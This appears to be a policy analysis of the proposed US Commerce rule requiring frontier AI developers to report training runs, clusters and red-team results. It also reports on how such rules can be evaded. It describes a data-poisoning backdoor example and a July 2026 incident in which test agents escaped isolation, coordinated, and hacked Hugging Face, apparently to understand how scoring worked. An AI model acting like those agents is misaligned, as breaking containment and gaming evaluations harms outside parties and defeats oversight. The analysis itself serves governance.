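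OpenAI's GPT-4.5 is below the threshold, at an estimated 6.4 × 10^25, but the estimate is low-precision. For some models, Epoch estimates compute from test scores. When it tried this method on models with known compute, it was off by a factor of 2.2 on average. An underestimate that large would put GPT-4.5 at 1.4 × 10^26, above the threshold. Epoch gives no figure for several other models, including OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

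In its May 2025 report, Epoch AI projected that about 30 notable models would be trained with more than 10^26 operations by the start of 2027, and more than 200 by 2030. Its cautious scenario for 2027 gives 10 models and its aggressive one gives 80. Epoch counts all versions of one pre-trained model as a single model, so a rule that treated each version separately would cover many more. Most of these models will presumably come from a few companies, but BIS would still have had far more reports to read than it planned for in 2024.

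### The case for counting compute

Heim and Koessler support compute thresholds, but they acknowledge that more compute doesn't always mean more danger. More training compute tends to lower a model's loss, which is a measure of its prediction errors. Lower loss tends to come with greater capabilities, and greater capabilities tend to bring greater risks. Because each of these relationships is loose, they call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk. They argue that regulators should use it only as an initial filter to find models that deserve a closer look, and should test those models to decide what safeguards to require.

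They compare this to how the US Environmental Protection Agency assesses ecological risks. The agency first checks whether a contaminant's concentration exceeds a set level, and carries out a full assessment only if it does. Under Biden's order, a company that passed the threshold had to report to the government, which is a lighter burden than a ban or a license requirement. A crude measure is easier to justify when a company caught by mistake only has to do some paperwork.

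The other main argument for a compute threshold is timing. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, warns that by the time a developer learns what a model can do, someone may already have stolen or misused it. But a frontier training run ties up tens of thousands of chips and costs many millions of dollars, so the developer has to work out its total compute before the run starts, and can give the government that number with little extra work.

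A compute threshold also spares most of the industry from reporting. Belfield expected only a few companies to be capable of frontier training runs, each doing one or two a year. A startup or university group doesn't pass 10^26 operations by accident, and a company that can afford such a run can afford to report it. This advantage weakens as computing gets cheaper. Heim and Koessler cite a finding that the computing power a dollar buys in AI chips doubles about every 2.1 years. At that rate, their $70 million run would cost about $35 million by late 2026.

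### Objections and replies

Developers keep finding ways to get the same abilities from less compute, so the models that fall below a fixed threshold become more capable every year. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes the researcher Sara Hooker, who calls hard-coded thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Grok 4 offers some support for her view. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, xAI pre-trained it on more data than any earlier model, but evaluators did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5. Some observers suspected that xAI lacked its rivals' more efficient training methods.

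Heim and Koessler reply that this kind of progress is gradual and that regulators can move the line. Biden's order required the Secretary to keep the conditions up to date, but it isn't obvious which way to move the line. Efficiency gains are a reason to lower it, since a smaller run now produces a model that used to need a larger one. But chips are also getting cheaper and more models are crossing the line, which are reasons to raise it, and BIS suggested in 2024 that updates might limit how many companies were covered. Raising the line would keep the number of reports manageable but exempt models at least as capable as those that had worried the government in 2023.

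**Reinforcement learning and other fine-tuning.** Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pre-training. They said fine-tuning usually added about 1 percent to pre-training compute, and 14 percent in the largest case they knew of among large models. Developers also fine-tune the same model many times, so remeasuring the total each time would be tedious. But they acknowledged that fine-tuning can improve performance as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. A model that used 2 × 10^25 operations, about as many as GPT-4, could then perform like one that used 10^26 or more, and its developer would not have to report it.

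The argument for leaving out fine-tuning also holds only if fine-tuning remains a small share of training compute. If a developer uses as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pre-training, leaving it out misses half of the total. The order's wording handles this better than the proposed rule's because it covers all the computing power used to train the model.

**Distillation** trains a small model on the answers of a large one, giving it much of the large model's ability for a fraction of the compute. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) says that distillation "decouples" what a model can do from the original training run. When a company distills its own large model, the government should already have a report on the original, so it would know roughly what to expect. The reporting gap is more serious when the original belongs to another developer, particularly a foreign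 one that doesn't have to report to BIS.

**Compute at run time.** Models can also do better on hard problems by using more computing for each answer, for example by reasoning at length or making many attempts and picking the best. *Beyond Training* (2026) finds that none of the existing training thresholds accounts for this. It also lists other ways to reach frontier abilities while staying under a training threshold, including reusing parts of existing models and expanding a smaller model into a larger one.

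*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* suggests adding run-time compute to the measure. That would be difficult for a rule that has to work before training starts, because the amount depends on how people later use the model. It might be better to keep the training trigger and ask companies to test their models with plenty of run-time compute. Heim and Koessler similarly argue that evaluators should test models after fine-tuning has improved them, since those are the versions people will use. But such testing would not cover a smaller model that falls below the trigger and becomes dangerous when someone runs it for long enough.

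Outsiders can't tell whether GPT-4.5 or Claude Opus 4 used more than 10^26 operations in training, so they couldn't tell whether the developers had obeyed a rule based on that number. The developers know, and a mandatory report would give the government the figure that Epoch has to estimate. A company could still miscount or lie. Heim and Koessler suggest that cloud providers could check a developer's total without seeing the model or its training data, since they can see how heavily a customer uses their chips. This check is less useful for companies such as Meta and Google that own their data centers.

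The cluster trigger provided another check, because officials who knew where the large clusters were could ask what a company was doing with them. A developer could have tried to avoid this trigger by spreading a training run over many smaller groups of chips with slow links between them. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) concludes that new training methods have made this more feasible. It recommends requiring owners to register clusters above a set speed or amount of chip memory, along with whistleblowing, chip tracking and forensic accounting. Spreading out the chips would not have changed a developer's duty under the order, since the 10^26 trigger applied wherever the training took place, but it would have made a false report harder to detect.

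## What did companies have to report, and when would the government have known?

A company above the compute threshold had to report on at least four subjects. BIS wrote in its Federal Register proposal that its questions to each company "must address, but may not be limited to" these subjects.

Companies had to describe any dual-use foundation model they were training or planning to train, and how they protected the training process against "sophisticated threats", which include tampering as well as theft. For example, somebody who added doctored documents to the training data might cause a model to write insecure code whenever a certain phrase appeared, and the developer might not notice until customers were using the model.

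Companies also had to state who owned each model's weights, who possessed them, and what physical and digital security protected them. The owner and the holder can differ because a developer may keep its models on a cloud provider's machines. BIS planned to use the answers to judge which models were secure enough to build into defense products, but it would have relied on the companies' own descriptions because the proposal did not provide for government tests of their security.

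The third subject was red-team results and any steps the company had taken in response, such as adding a filter that blocks questions about pathogens. The proposal left open whether companies had to report scores both with and without such safeguards. Scores with the filter on would not show what someone who stole the model's weights could do with it, because they could run the model without the filter.

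Finally, BIS could ask for other information about a model's safety and reliability, or about "activities or risks" that concerned national security. BIS attributed this catch-all to Biden's order, although the order's list ends with the red-team results. The catch-all would have let BIS ask about almost anything that had gone wrong with a model, but only if BIS knew to ask.

### The dangers that red-team results had to cover

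BIS wanted the results of any red-team testing on four dangers, which it took from the order:

- **Biological weapons:** whether the model makes it easier for terrorists and other non-state groups to develop, acquire or use them.
- **Software exploits:** whether it can discover flaws in software and write code that takes advantage of them.
- **Influence on real or virtual events:** whether it can use software or tools to bring things about. BIS did not define this further, but it seems to cover a model that acts for itself, for instance by operating a company's accounts or industrial equipment.
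- **Self-replication:** whether it can copy itself or spread to other machines.

The list of four dangers is narrower than the order's definition of a dual-use model, which also mentions chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, and deception that lets a model escape human control. *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024), a press release from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), described the reports as covering all of those weapons. The list appears only in BIS's explanation of the proposal. The regulation itself would have required results from "relevant" red-team testing, without saying what was relevant. BIS could have clarified this in its questions, but a company deciding in advance which tests to run would have had to guess.

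### The 2024 survey

The government has put these questions to AI companies only once, in the survey that BIS sent on 26 January 2024. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo had said at Stanford University that the survey was coming, according to the law firm Akin Gump's *White House Announces New Rules Requiring Tech Companies to Inform Government* (2024). BIS said it surveyed companies it had identified as developing, or planning to develop, potential dual-use foundation models, but it did not name them or say how many there were.

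BIS sent companies the survey on a Friday. By the following Monday, when they had had little time to respond, the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions Following President Biden's Landmark Executive Order* (2024) listed the use of the DPA "to compel developers" among the administration's completed actions.

Nine months later, the White House's *Key AI Accomplishments* (2024) stated that the companies had notified the Commerce Department of their red-team results, their plans to train powerful models, and their large computing clusters. The Department of Commerce issued a nearly identical statement, and neither document gave any results or named any companies.

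Neither statement made clear whether every recipient had answered. In its September proposal, BIS said that companies that had already submitted "complete information" would not have to submit it again, so others may have submitted incomplete answers or none. The public also doesn't know exactly what BIS asked, whether any company objected, what the red teams found, or whether any official changed a decision because of it. For the 2011 telecom survey, BIS at least disclosed that 89 network operators had responded.

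The only known use of the AI survey was to prepare for the proposed rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) called it a "pilot survey" in its September 2024 press release. Two months earlier, Thea Kendler, the Assistant Secretary of Commerce who would sign the proposal, testified to senators that the DPA let BIS issue "highly confidential and bespoke surveys" that informed export controls and other security policy (transcript in the Senate Banking Committee's *Advancing National Security Through Export Controls*, 2026). She may have had the AI survey in mind, but she did not mention it in her prepared statement.

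BIS estimated that the rule would cover anywhere from zero to fifteen companies, which is also puzzling because by September it had already asked the most likely candidates about their models and clusters. The answers may have been unclear, or BIS may have chosen a wide range to avoid revealing anything a company had told it in confidence.

### The quarterly procedure

The proposed rule would have replaced the one-off survey with a cycle that started again every three months:

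1. **Notice.** By 15 April, 15 July, 15 October and 15 January, a company would email BIS if it was carrying out a training run above the threshold or acquiring a large cluster, or planned to do so within six months. The notice due on 15 April, for example, would include all plans up to 15 October.
2. **Questions.** BIS would send the company questions on the four subjects. The rule set no deadline for BIS to do this.
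3. **Answers.** The company would have 30 calendar days to respond.
4. **Corrections.** If BIS found the notice or the answers incomplete, the company would have 14 days to resubmit them, and another 14 each time BIS found that something was still missing.
5. **Clarifications.** If BIS did not understand an answer, it could ask more questions, and the company would have seven days to reply unless it requested an extension.

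Companies that had completed the 2024 survey would have had to report only what had changed since then.

A company that stopped training large models would still have had to confirm by email for seven quarters in a row that it had nothing to report. If it gave its last notice of a training run on 15 April 2025, its final confirmation would have been due on 15 January 2027.

These confirmations created a gap for older models. Under the regulation's wording, BIS would ask its questions after a company gave notice of a new or planned training run or cluster. A company might train one large model, plan no others, and discover a year later that the model can help make a pathogen more dangerous. It could truthfully tell BIS that it had no "applicable activities" to report, and BIS would have had no scheduled occasion to ask about the discovery. BIS's explanation suggests otherwise, because it describes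 companies confirming that there had been no "additions, updates, or changes" to their earlier information. A final rule would have needed to reconcile the two. The problem is smaller for the leading developers, which usually have another large run planned.

### A training run decided in February

Suppose the rule had been in force in 2025, and a developer decided on 10 February to begin a training run of 2 × 10^26 operations on 1 June. The table below assumes that BIS takes two weeks to send its questions and finds the first set of answers incomplete after eleven days.

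| Date | Event | Days since the decision |
|---|---|---|
| 10 February | The company decides on the run | 0 |
| 15 April | Notice due | 64 |
| 29 April | BIS sends questions | 78 |
| 29 May | Answers due | 108 |
| 1 June | Training begins | 111 |
| 9 June | BIS returns the answers as incomplete | 119 |
| 23 June | Corrected answers due | 133 |

The government would have known about the planned run nearly seven weeks before it began, but would not have received a complete account until three weeks into training. If BIS had sent its questions on the day of the notice and the company had answered fully the first time, the account would have been due on 15 May, before training started. The timing would therefore have depended heavily on how quickly BIS acted, which the rule did not guarantee.

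The amount of warning also depended on when the company decided to train. A company that decided on 16 April to begin training on 1 May would have just missed a notice date, and would not have had to notify the government until 15 July, 75 days into the run. At the largest data centers of late 2026, a company could finish a run of 10^26 operations in less than a week, so it could complete the run between two notice dates and would only have to report it afterwards.

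Red-team results would have come later still. In June the company could explain how it planned to test the model, but the model would not be finished. Suppose training ended on 31 August, the company spent September on red-team tests, and it released the model to the public on 1 October. The next notice would be due on 15 October. If BIS again took two weeks to send questions, the company could wait until 28 November, 58 days after the release, to hand over the results.

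The proposed reporting schedule falls short of what the White House said it wanted. Ben Buchanan, Biden's special adviser on AI, told Boak (2024), in *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act*, that the aim was "to know AI systems are safe before they're released to the public". The proposed rule tied its deadlines to the calendar and did not mention release dates. A careful company might report early, but a company could also meet every deadline and still release a model before sending in its results.

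### The Hugging Face break-in

An accident during testing in July 2026 showed how poorly quarterly reporting can suit a sudden discovery. OpenAI was running a cybersecurity test on AI agents, models that carry out tasks by themselves using tools such as a web browser. Between 11 and 13 July, the agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried it out, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

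METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) that about 1,200 agents, which should have been isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to understand how the test's scoring worked.

If the proposed rule had been in force, the break-in would not have triggered a report, because the rule required companies to give notice only of training runs and clusters. The July notice would have been due on the 15th, five days before OpenAI identified its agents as the likely attackers. The next would have been due on 15 October, 87 days after that discovery and 50 days after OpenAI and METR published their findings on 26 August. Even that notice would not have had to mention the break-in. OpenAI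 would have provided details in answer to questions from BIS, and if BIS had asked on the day of the notice, OpenAI would have had until 14 November to respond.

BIS might have found out sooner with lucky timing. If OpenAI's July notice had listed a planned training run and BIS had sent its questions the same day, the answers would have been due on 14 August. A broad question about national security risks could then have led OpenAI to disclose the incident. But BIS described the quarterly reports as covering activities "that occurred during that quarter", so OpenAI could have argued that a July incident belonged in the October report.

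BIS could also have used section 705 to send OpenAI a separate demand at any time, but it would have needed some reason to suspect OpenAI, and the quarterly reports would not have supplied one. BIS's list of dangers included finding and exploiting software flaws, but the rule neither required companies to report emergencies nor gave them a way to do so.

### Test results without a duty to test

A faster schedule would not have fixed a more basic weakness. BIS asked for the results of tests that a company "has conducted", but the rule did not require companies to run any tests, set a standard for the tests they ran, or provide for anyone to check the results.

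Three developers with equally capable models could file very different reports. One might hire biologists to spend a month finding out how much its model helps a novice plan work with a dangerous virus, and report that it helps somewhat. Another might give its model 200 multiple-choice questions about biology and report no serious concern. The third might run no biological tests and have no biological results to report. The developer that tested most carefully would look the most dangerous. A company worried about the government's reaction would therefore have a reason to test less, or to stop testing once it had a reassuring answer.

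This incentive had some limits. Leading developers had already promised in July 2023 to red-team their models, and they have their own reasons to avoid releasing one that helps somebody commit mass murder. BIS could have asked each company which tests it had run, who ran them, for how long, and with which safeguards switched off. Officials would have learned something useful even if the answer was "none", but they could not have used this rule to order the company to run the missing test.

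There was also no agreed way to compare results. Boak reported that, at the time of the 2024 survey, companies had committed to certain categories of safety test but did not yet have to follow a common standard. Biden's order had tried to deal with this by linking the results to NIST's testing guidelines. BIS's proposed regulation left out that link and asked only for results from "relevant" red-team testing. BIS said in its press release that the information would be vital for ensuring that AI technologies "meet stringent standards for safety and reliability", but the proposal contained no such standards.

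BIS could send an incomplete answer back to the company or ask about an unclear one, but neither step would catch a wrong answer that was complete and clear. A company could give such an answer without lying, because its testers might have prompted the model poorly or tested an early version that was weaker than the one it released. To find such mistakes, officials would have needed to examine the transcripts, question the testers or try the model themselves.

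### What the public comments asked for

BIS accepted comments on the proposal until 11 October 2024. An agency normally answers its critics in the final rule, but BIS never published one, so the available replies are mostly the reasons it gave in the proposal.

BIS argued that quarterly notices would give the government timely information while letting companies plan around fixed dates. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI, thought quarterly reporting was too slow for some discoveries. Its comment, *BIS Rule for Establishment of Reporting Requirements* (Chaudhry, 2024), warned that a quarterly snapshot would have limited use without context and asked for some reports within a week of discovery. Under such a rule, OpenAI might have had to report the Hugging Face break-in by 27 July, eighty days before the October notice.

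The two schedules could easily work together, because training plans change slowly enough to report quarterly, while accidents need to be reported sooner. Defining what counts as a discovery would be harder. Red teams constantly find small problems, and a company that had to report each one within a week would send BIS too many trivial reports. A short list of serious events, such as a model breaking into an outside system or a theft of weights, would be easier to follow.

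Other suggestions would have helped BIS check and understand what companies told it. The Future of Life Institute wanted a confidential channel through which workers could report information important to national defense. Palisade Research, a group that studies dangerous AI capabilities, recommended in its *Response to DOC Proposed AI Reporting* that BIS interview employees about their models, their safety concerns and what they expected to come next. Interviews could reveal that engineers were more worried than the written report suggested. Palisade also wanted companies to fill in a summary form that non-experts could read, and to forecast when they or others would develop models with particular dangerous abilities. The forecasts would have been guesses, but officials preparing a defense need some idea of what future models will be able to do.

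BIS and opponents of the rule both worried about data security, and BIS had asked for advice on it. The Americans for Prosperity Foundation (2024), a free-market advocacy group, asked BIS to withdraw the rule, saying it would threaten companies' proprietary information. BIS answered that section 705 made the reports confidential. That would deter officials from leaking them but do little to stop hackers.

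In July 2024, Kendler told the Senate Banking Committee that BIS staff relied on licensing and enforcement systems dating from 2006 and 2008. She asked for money to modernize and secure the bureau's technology, after its budget had stayed at $191 million for two years. She did not say that AI reports would go into those systems, and the proposal left the method of submission for later instructions. But it did specify that companies would email their first notices, which could reveal a secret training run up to six months in advance. Section 705 allows officials to inspect records and premises, so BIS could have read the most dangerous red-team transcripts at the company's offices instead of collecting copies.

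The Americans for Prosperity Foundation also called the requirements burdensome and said they could stifle innovation. BIS estimated that they would take all companies together 5,000 hours a year, about as much as two and a half full-time employees work. If fifteen companies split those hours equally and staff time cost $200 an hour, each would spend roughly $67,000 a year, or about 0.1% of the $70 million that Heim and Koessler estimated for a single training run at the threshold.

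BIS did not explain how it estimated 5,000 hours, and the figure may be too low. Engineers would have to gather the answers, lawyers would have to review them, and BIS could add questions about anything related to safety or national security. But even ten times as many hours would be a small expense for companies of this size. The objection about proprietary information is stronger, because one stolen report could cost a developer far more than years of paperwork.

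## Does the Defense Production Act authorize these reports?

No court has ruled on this question. *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* (Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues, July 2024) reported that nobody had sued over the reporting duty, and no lawsuit by an AI company has come to light since. Once Trump revoked the order, companies had nothing left to challenge. The leading developers also had little reason to sue, since they had already promised to share information about risks.

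BIS had a good statutory argument for asking about training plans, computing clusters and security. Its argument for collecting red-team results, especially on biological weapons, was weaker but still plausible.

Critics and defenders agree that section 705 covers many kinds of information. Mehra (2025) makes the fullest case against Biden's order in *Executive Orders on AI*, a brief for the Mercatus Center, a free-market research center. Even she accepts that the section's language would give the President "significant discretion" over reporting requirements. The dispute is about purpose, because the information has to help the government administer the DPA or study the industrial base, and critics say Biden wanted it in order to regulate AI safety.

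### The government's argument

The government's argument, most of which BIS set out in the Federal Register, has four steps:

1. The DPA serves the national defense, which includes homeland security and the protection of critical infrastructure.
2. Defense manufacturers use AI, so the companies that develop the most capable models are part of the industrial base.
3. The government needs safety results to judge whether the industrial base can rely on those models.
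4. AI changes quickly, so a useful study of the industry has to be continuous.

In 1950 the term **national defense** covered only military and atomic energy operations. Congress added energy production in 1980, emergency preparedness in 1994, and critical infrastructure after the attacks of 11 September 2001, according to Mehra's history of the Act. The current definition also includes homeland security, which the DPA defines to include efforts to prevent terrorist attacks. Critical infrastructure means "physical or cyber-based" systems so vital that losing them would debilitate national security, including economic security and public health. Emergency preparedness includes preparing for a hazard to the civilian population or minimizing its effects, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *The AI Executive Order*.

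A model that could help terrorists make a pathogen or attack a power grid is clearly relevant to national defense in this sense. BIS quoted the part of the definition that mentions homeland security but left out the next sentence, which covers emergency preparedness and critical infrastructure and is some of the best evidence for its position. Judges would read the whole definition, but they normally judge a rule by the reasons the agency gave for it, so BIS should have relied on that sentence in a final rule.

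The definition covers only "programs for" the listed purposes and any "directly related activity", so a company could argue that a report must help an actual government program. A general interest in making the country safer might not be enough.

The DPA defines the domestic industrial base to include companies that the government could reasonably expect to supply its defense needs in peacetime or war. BIS said that manufacturers of defense products already used AI, for example to make aircraft, tanks and missile launchers more accurate and maneuverable, and to help satellites and radar filter out noise. It also said that cybersecurity companies used AI to respond to attacks faster.

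Most of these examples involve specialized systems, whereas the reporting duty applied to very large general-purpose models. BIS predicted that these models would improve the same products and that US manufacturers would need them to compete internationally. The forecast was reasonable in 2024, and events have since supported it. By February 2026, Anthropic had a Pentagon contract, and the Secretary of Defense was threatening to use Title I to get its model on the Pentagon's terms. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, points out that Biden's earlier use of the Act makes it harder for a company to argue that it doesn't cover AI at all.

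The government had also studied the industry nearly thirty years before Biden's order. Bullock and colleagues found a Commerce Department assessment of the US artificial intelligence sector from August 1994.

### BIS's four reasons for wanting the information

BIS gave four reasons why the industrial base needed these reports. These reasons support different parts of the questionnaire, and not all of them support collecting red-team results.

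**Availability.** BIS wanted to ensure that defense manufacturers could get American models, so it needed to know how many companies were developing them, what kinds they planned and who had the necessary hardware. This is an ordinary subject for an industry study, and it easily justifies the questions about training runs and clusters, but it does little to justify those about dangerous abilities. A model's ability to help somebody grow a virus doesn't usually affect whether an aircraft manufacturer can buy it, unless the developer decides that the model is too dangerous to sell.

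**Reliability.** BIS warned that products built on these models might behave unpredictably and cause accidents, so it wanted to know how companies had trained their models to respond to different inputs and how they had tested them. This concern supports collecting a good deal of test data. For instance, a weapons manufacturer should know whether a model tends to copy itself onto other machines before installing it. But reliability is a poor reason for collecting results on biological weapons, because a model can give a terrorist accurate laboratory instructions without malfunctioning.

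**Cybersecurity.** The Defense Department can't depend on a model that an enemy could disable or manipulate. This supports asking companies how they protect their training process and model weights, and collecting results from red teams that tried to trick a model into ignoring its instructions.

Bullock and colleagues cite a useful precedent, BIS's 2018 study of suppliers for the C-17, a military cargo plane. More than ten pages of the study cover physical and cyber security expenditures. But the study looked at how well manufacturers protected themselves, while red-team results on software exploits measure how well a model can attack somebody else.

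**Hostile use.** BIS also said it had to prepare the defense industrial base for enemies who used AI to develop weapons. Of its four reasons, only this one clearly covers all the red-team results BIS wanted, including those on biological weapons, but it is also the one least connected to the industrial base.

BIS tried to connect the test results to the DPA by saying they would show whether the government needed to invest in the industrial base to counteract a dangerous ability. If a red team found that a model can help untrained people produce a particular virus, for example, officials could use Title III to pay manufacturers to expand production of masks or vaccines against it. The red-team result would then help the government carry out the DPA, so collecting it would meet the requirement in section 705. The Defense Department made a similar investment in April 2020, when it awarded $133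 million under Title III for N95 masks.

The connection is weaker if officials only want to persuade the developer to improve its safety filter. BIS said it also wanted to ensure "adequate safeguards" against theft and misuse, which sounds more like regulating the developer than preparing defense manufacturers.

BIS's argument also needs a limit, because if possible misuse were enough, BIS could demand safety reports from almost any manufacturer. Terrorists can misuse fertilizer, trucks and laboratory equipment, for example. BIS could answer that it was asking only about a few very serious dangers, in products that defense companies were about to adopt. A judge would be more likely to accept that answer if BIS could name the investment decisions that the results would inform.

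### Can a study go on indefinitely?

Bullock and colleagues consider the open-ended reporting unusual because earlier surveys recorded an industry's condition at a particular time. But Section 705 doesn't say a study has to end, and the government can learn things from repeated reports that it would miss in a single survey, such as how fast training runs are growing.

An industry study normally produces findings about an industry, but BIS did not commit to producing a regular assessment for the Defense Department or anyone else. If it had planned one, it could have shown more easily that it was doing research and not just supervising developers.

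Peacetime use is also less of a problem than it might seem. Bullock and colleagues quote President George H. W. Bush, who said in 1992 that using section 705 to collect industrial data in peacetime would "intrude inappropriately" into the lives of business owners and workers. They acknowledge that the remark isn't binding but see it as evidence that Biden's use of the power was aggressive by historical standards. The remark matters less now that Congress has added industry studies to section 705. The DPA's statement of policy also refers to defense requirements "during peacetime".

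### Is the Act only about production?

Critics started preparing their case before the first reports were due. AllSides' *Conservatives prepare attack on Biden’s AI order* (2024) describes a campaign by the technology lobby, Republican lawmakers and conservative activists against what it calls Biden's use of "emergency powers".

The simplest objection is that a production law doesn't let the government oversee a technology's development. Twenty state attorneys general made this argument in a February 2024 letter to the Commerce Department. According to a press release from the Utah Attorney General, they said the DPA lets the President order materials for military defense but doesn't authorize him to supervise AI development. Fox News reported that they thought the Act let him encourage AI production but not regulate the technology's development.

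Their description fits Title I better than section 705, which expressly authorizes the government to collect information. The press release also objects to "mandatory testing", which the order did not impose.

Mehra, in a more careful version of the argument, accepts that section 705 exists but argues that its purpose must match that of the rest of the Act, which is to ensure supplies of critical goods and services. She says past presidents used the DPA for tangible needs in a crisis. AI was not in short supply, she argues, citing an estimate that the AI market brought in more than $214 billion in the year after Biden signed the order.

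Her own account of the Act's history includes some less tangible uses. Jimmy Carter used the Act to fund research into synthetic fuels during the energy crisis of the 1970s, and Ronald Reagan used it for research on rare earth mining, fiber optics and microelectronics. BIS also doesn't need to find a shortage before it studies an industry, since a study can be meant to find out whether a shortage or some other weakness is coming.

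Bullock and colleagues reply to critics that safety testing is as much a part of sophisticated manufacturing as injection molding. They also find it hard to imagine a court deciding that a dangerous technology's security flaws are irrelevant to an Act that promotes national security. The manufacturing comparison suits tests that find defects, because a factory that can't detect defects can't supply dependable products, but it is less suited to tests of what a criminal could do with a product that has no defect.

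Long before the order, others had doubts about how well the Act suited AI. In *A DPA for the 21st Century*, a 2021 paper from CSET, a Georgetown University research center, James Baker called the DPA one of the most important potential tools for governing AI. But Baker, a former chief judge of the US Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces, also thought Congress should update it.

### Was the real purpose to regulate safety?

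Mehra argues that the order was mostly about general social harms. She quotes passages on discrimination, disinformation, displaced workers and labels for AI-generated content, none of which has much to do with national defense. But those passages come from the order's introduction and general principles. Section 4.2, which requires the reports, says they are to ensure "the continuous availability of safe, reliable, and effective AI", including for national defense and critical infrastructure. The word "including" suggests that Biden had other purposes too, but defense was one of them from the start.

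Some of the administration's public statements are better evidence for Mehra's view. Bullock and colleagues quote Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo as saying in January 2024 that companies would have to share "the safety data—so we can review it". Ben Buchanan said the aim was to know that systems are safe before release. Neither statement mentions the industrial base.

A company could have used such statements to argue that BIS's official reasons were a pretext. That argument worked against the Commerce Department in 2019, after it tried to add a citizenship question to the census. The Supreme Court accepted that the department had broad discretion over census questions, but set the decision aside because the evidence showed that the department had contrived its stated reason, helping to enforce voting rights law.

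BIS would have been in a stronger position because the order had mentioned national defense before BIS wrote its explanation, and an agency can have several motives as long as its stated reason is genuine. Bullock and colleagues also note that in February 2022, twenty months before the order, a White House science council included "safe and/or secure AI" on its list of technologies important to national security. So the government hadn't invented the connection between AI safety and national security to justify the reports.

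Mehra proposes three requirements for a lawful AI order under the DPA: a concrete connection to national defense capabilities, a focus on specific threats, and measures that meet tangible defense needs. She takes the first from *Chamber of Commerce v. Reich*, a 1996 appeals court case about a labor order that President Bill Clinton had based on a federal purchasing law. Mehra says the judges emphasized the need for a clear "nexus" between an order and its statute, but they struck down Clinton's order because it conflicted with federal labor law. The nexus test is still sensible for section 705, because the section requires information to be "necessary or appropriate" to administering the Act.

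BIS's proposal would meet at least part of Mehra's test. BIS identified threats such as biological weapons and software attacks, and explained how the reports would help defense manufacturers. Mehra's brief doesn't address those explanations, although BIS had published them four months earlier. She expects courts to defer to a Trump order requiring AI companies to disclose security vulnerabilities, if the order was about foreign threats. She even suggests requiring developers to evaluate and train their models to counter enemy uses of AI, which would interfere with their work much more than a reporting duty would.

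### Did Congress have to mention AI?

In a July 2024 letter to Raimondo, published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2024), Senator Ted Cruz complained of "expansive, invasive, and novel requirements that Congress never expressly enacted into law". He wrote mostly about AI staff at the Commerce Department and didn't analyze section 705. A House member similarly said at a hearing that Congress had "wisely" not authorized the administration to regulate AI differently from other technologies.

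Section 705 applies to "any person", so it covers AI developers even though it doesn't mention AI. BIS had surveyed many other industries without a separate statute for each. Congress often writes general laws so that it doesn't have to amend them for each new invention.

The complaint is more persuasive as part of a wider worry about the DPA. National Taxpayers Union's *Recent Defense Production Act Use on AI & Drug Manufacturing* asks Congress to consider reforms before renewing the Act, and quotes former Senate Banking chairman Phil Gramm, who called it "the most powerful and potentially dangerous American law". At a Senate Banking Committee hearing, Senator Katie Britt objected to Biden's use of the Act for solar panel parts. Mehra criticizes presidents of both parties, including Trump for using the Act to keep meat-processing plants open during the pandemic and Biden for using it to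 speed up baby formula production.

These disputes involve other parts of the Act, so they don't reveal what section 705 means. But judges who think that presidents have been stretching the DPA for years might be less willing to accept another broad reading of it.

### Less deference to agencies

Under *Chevron v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1984), courts generally accepted an agency's reasonable interpretation of an ambiguous law it administered. The Supreme Court ended this practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* in June 2024, so judges now have to decide for themselves what a statute means.

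The change could matter for a phrase like "industry studies". Before *Loper Bright*, BIS might have won by showing that it was reasonable to count quarterly safety reports as a study. Now it would have to persuade the judge that this was the best reading. An article from NDU Press (2025), the National Defense University's publisher, discusses how this change could affect the DPA in a military emergency. In its hypothetical scenario, large defense contractors sue over the government's demands, and all their cases survive the first attempts to dismiss them. The scenario involves wartime mobilization, though, which would cost companies far more than a questionnaire.

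*Loper Bright* leaves in place the discretion that Congress gives the executive branch. The Court recognized that Congress sometimes grants discretion with flexible words such as "appropriate", and section 705 lets the President obtain what is "necessary or appropriate, in his discretion". A judge would therefore decide what counts as administering the DPA or studying the industrial base, but officials would have a good deal of freedom to choose their questions within those limits.

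Courts can also give weight to an agency's consistent, long-held interpretation. BIS's long record of mandatory surveys would help it defend ordinary questions about production and security, but not quarterly reports on a product's dangerous abilities.

### The major questions doctrine

Under the major questions doctrine, courts require clear authorization from Congress before an agency can make a decision of great economic or political significance. In the leading case, *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court decided that Congress had not clearly authorized the Environmental Protection Agency to move electricity generation away from coal under a little-used part of the Clean Air Act. In a passage that Mehra quotes, the Court said that judges should "hesitate" before accepting extraordinary claims of authority.

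Mehra thinks the AI reports might qualify because companies would need specialized staff to prepare them and compliance could delay their products. She also cites political interest in AI. State legislators introduced 694 AI bills in 45 states in 2024, and members of Congress had introduced more than 120 without passing any major restrictions. She admits that no cost figures are readily available and that courts have traditionally applied the doctrine to agency regulations, not executive orders. The second problem would have disappeared if BIS had finalized its rule.

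The economic part of her argument is weak. At $200 an hour, the reports would cost the companies together about $100 million a year even if they took a hundred times as long as BIS estimated. By comparison, the Supreme Court applied the doctrine in 2023 to a plan that would have cancelled about $430 billion in student debt.

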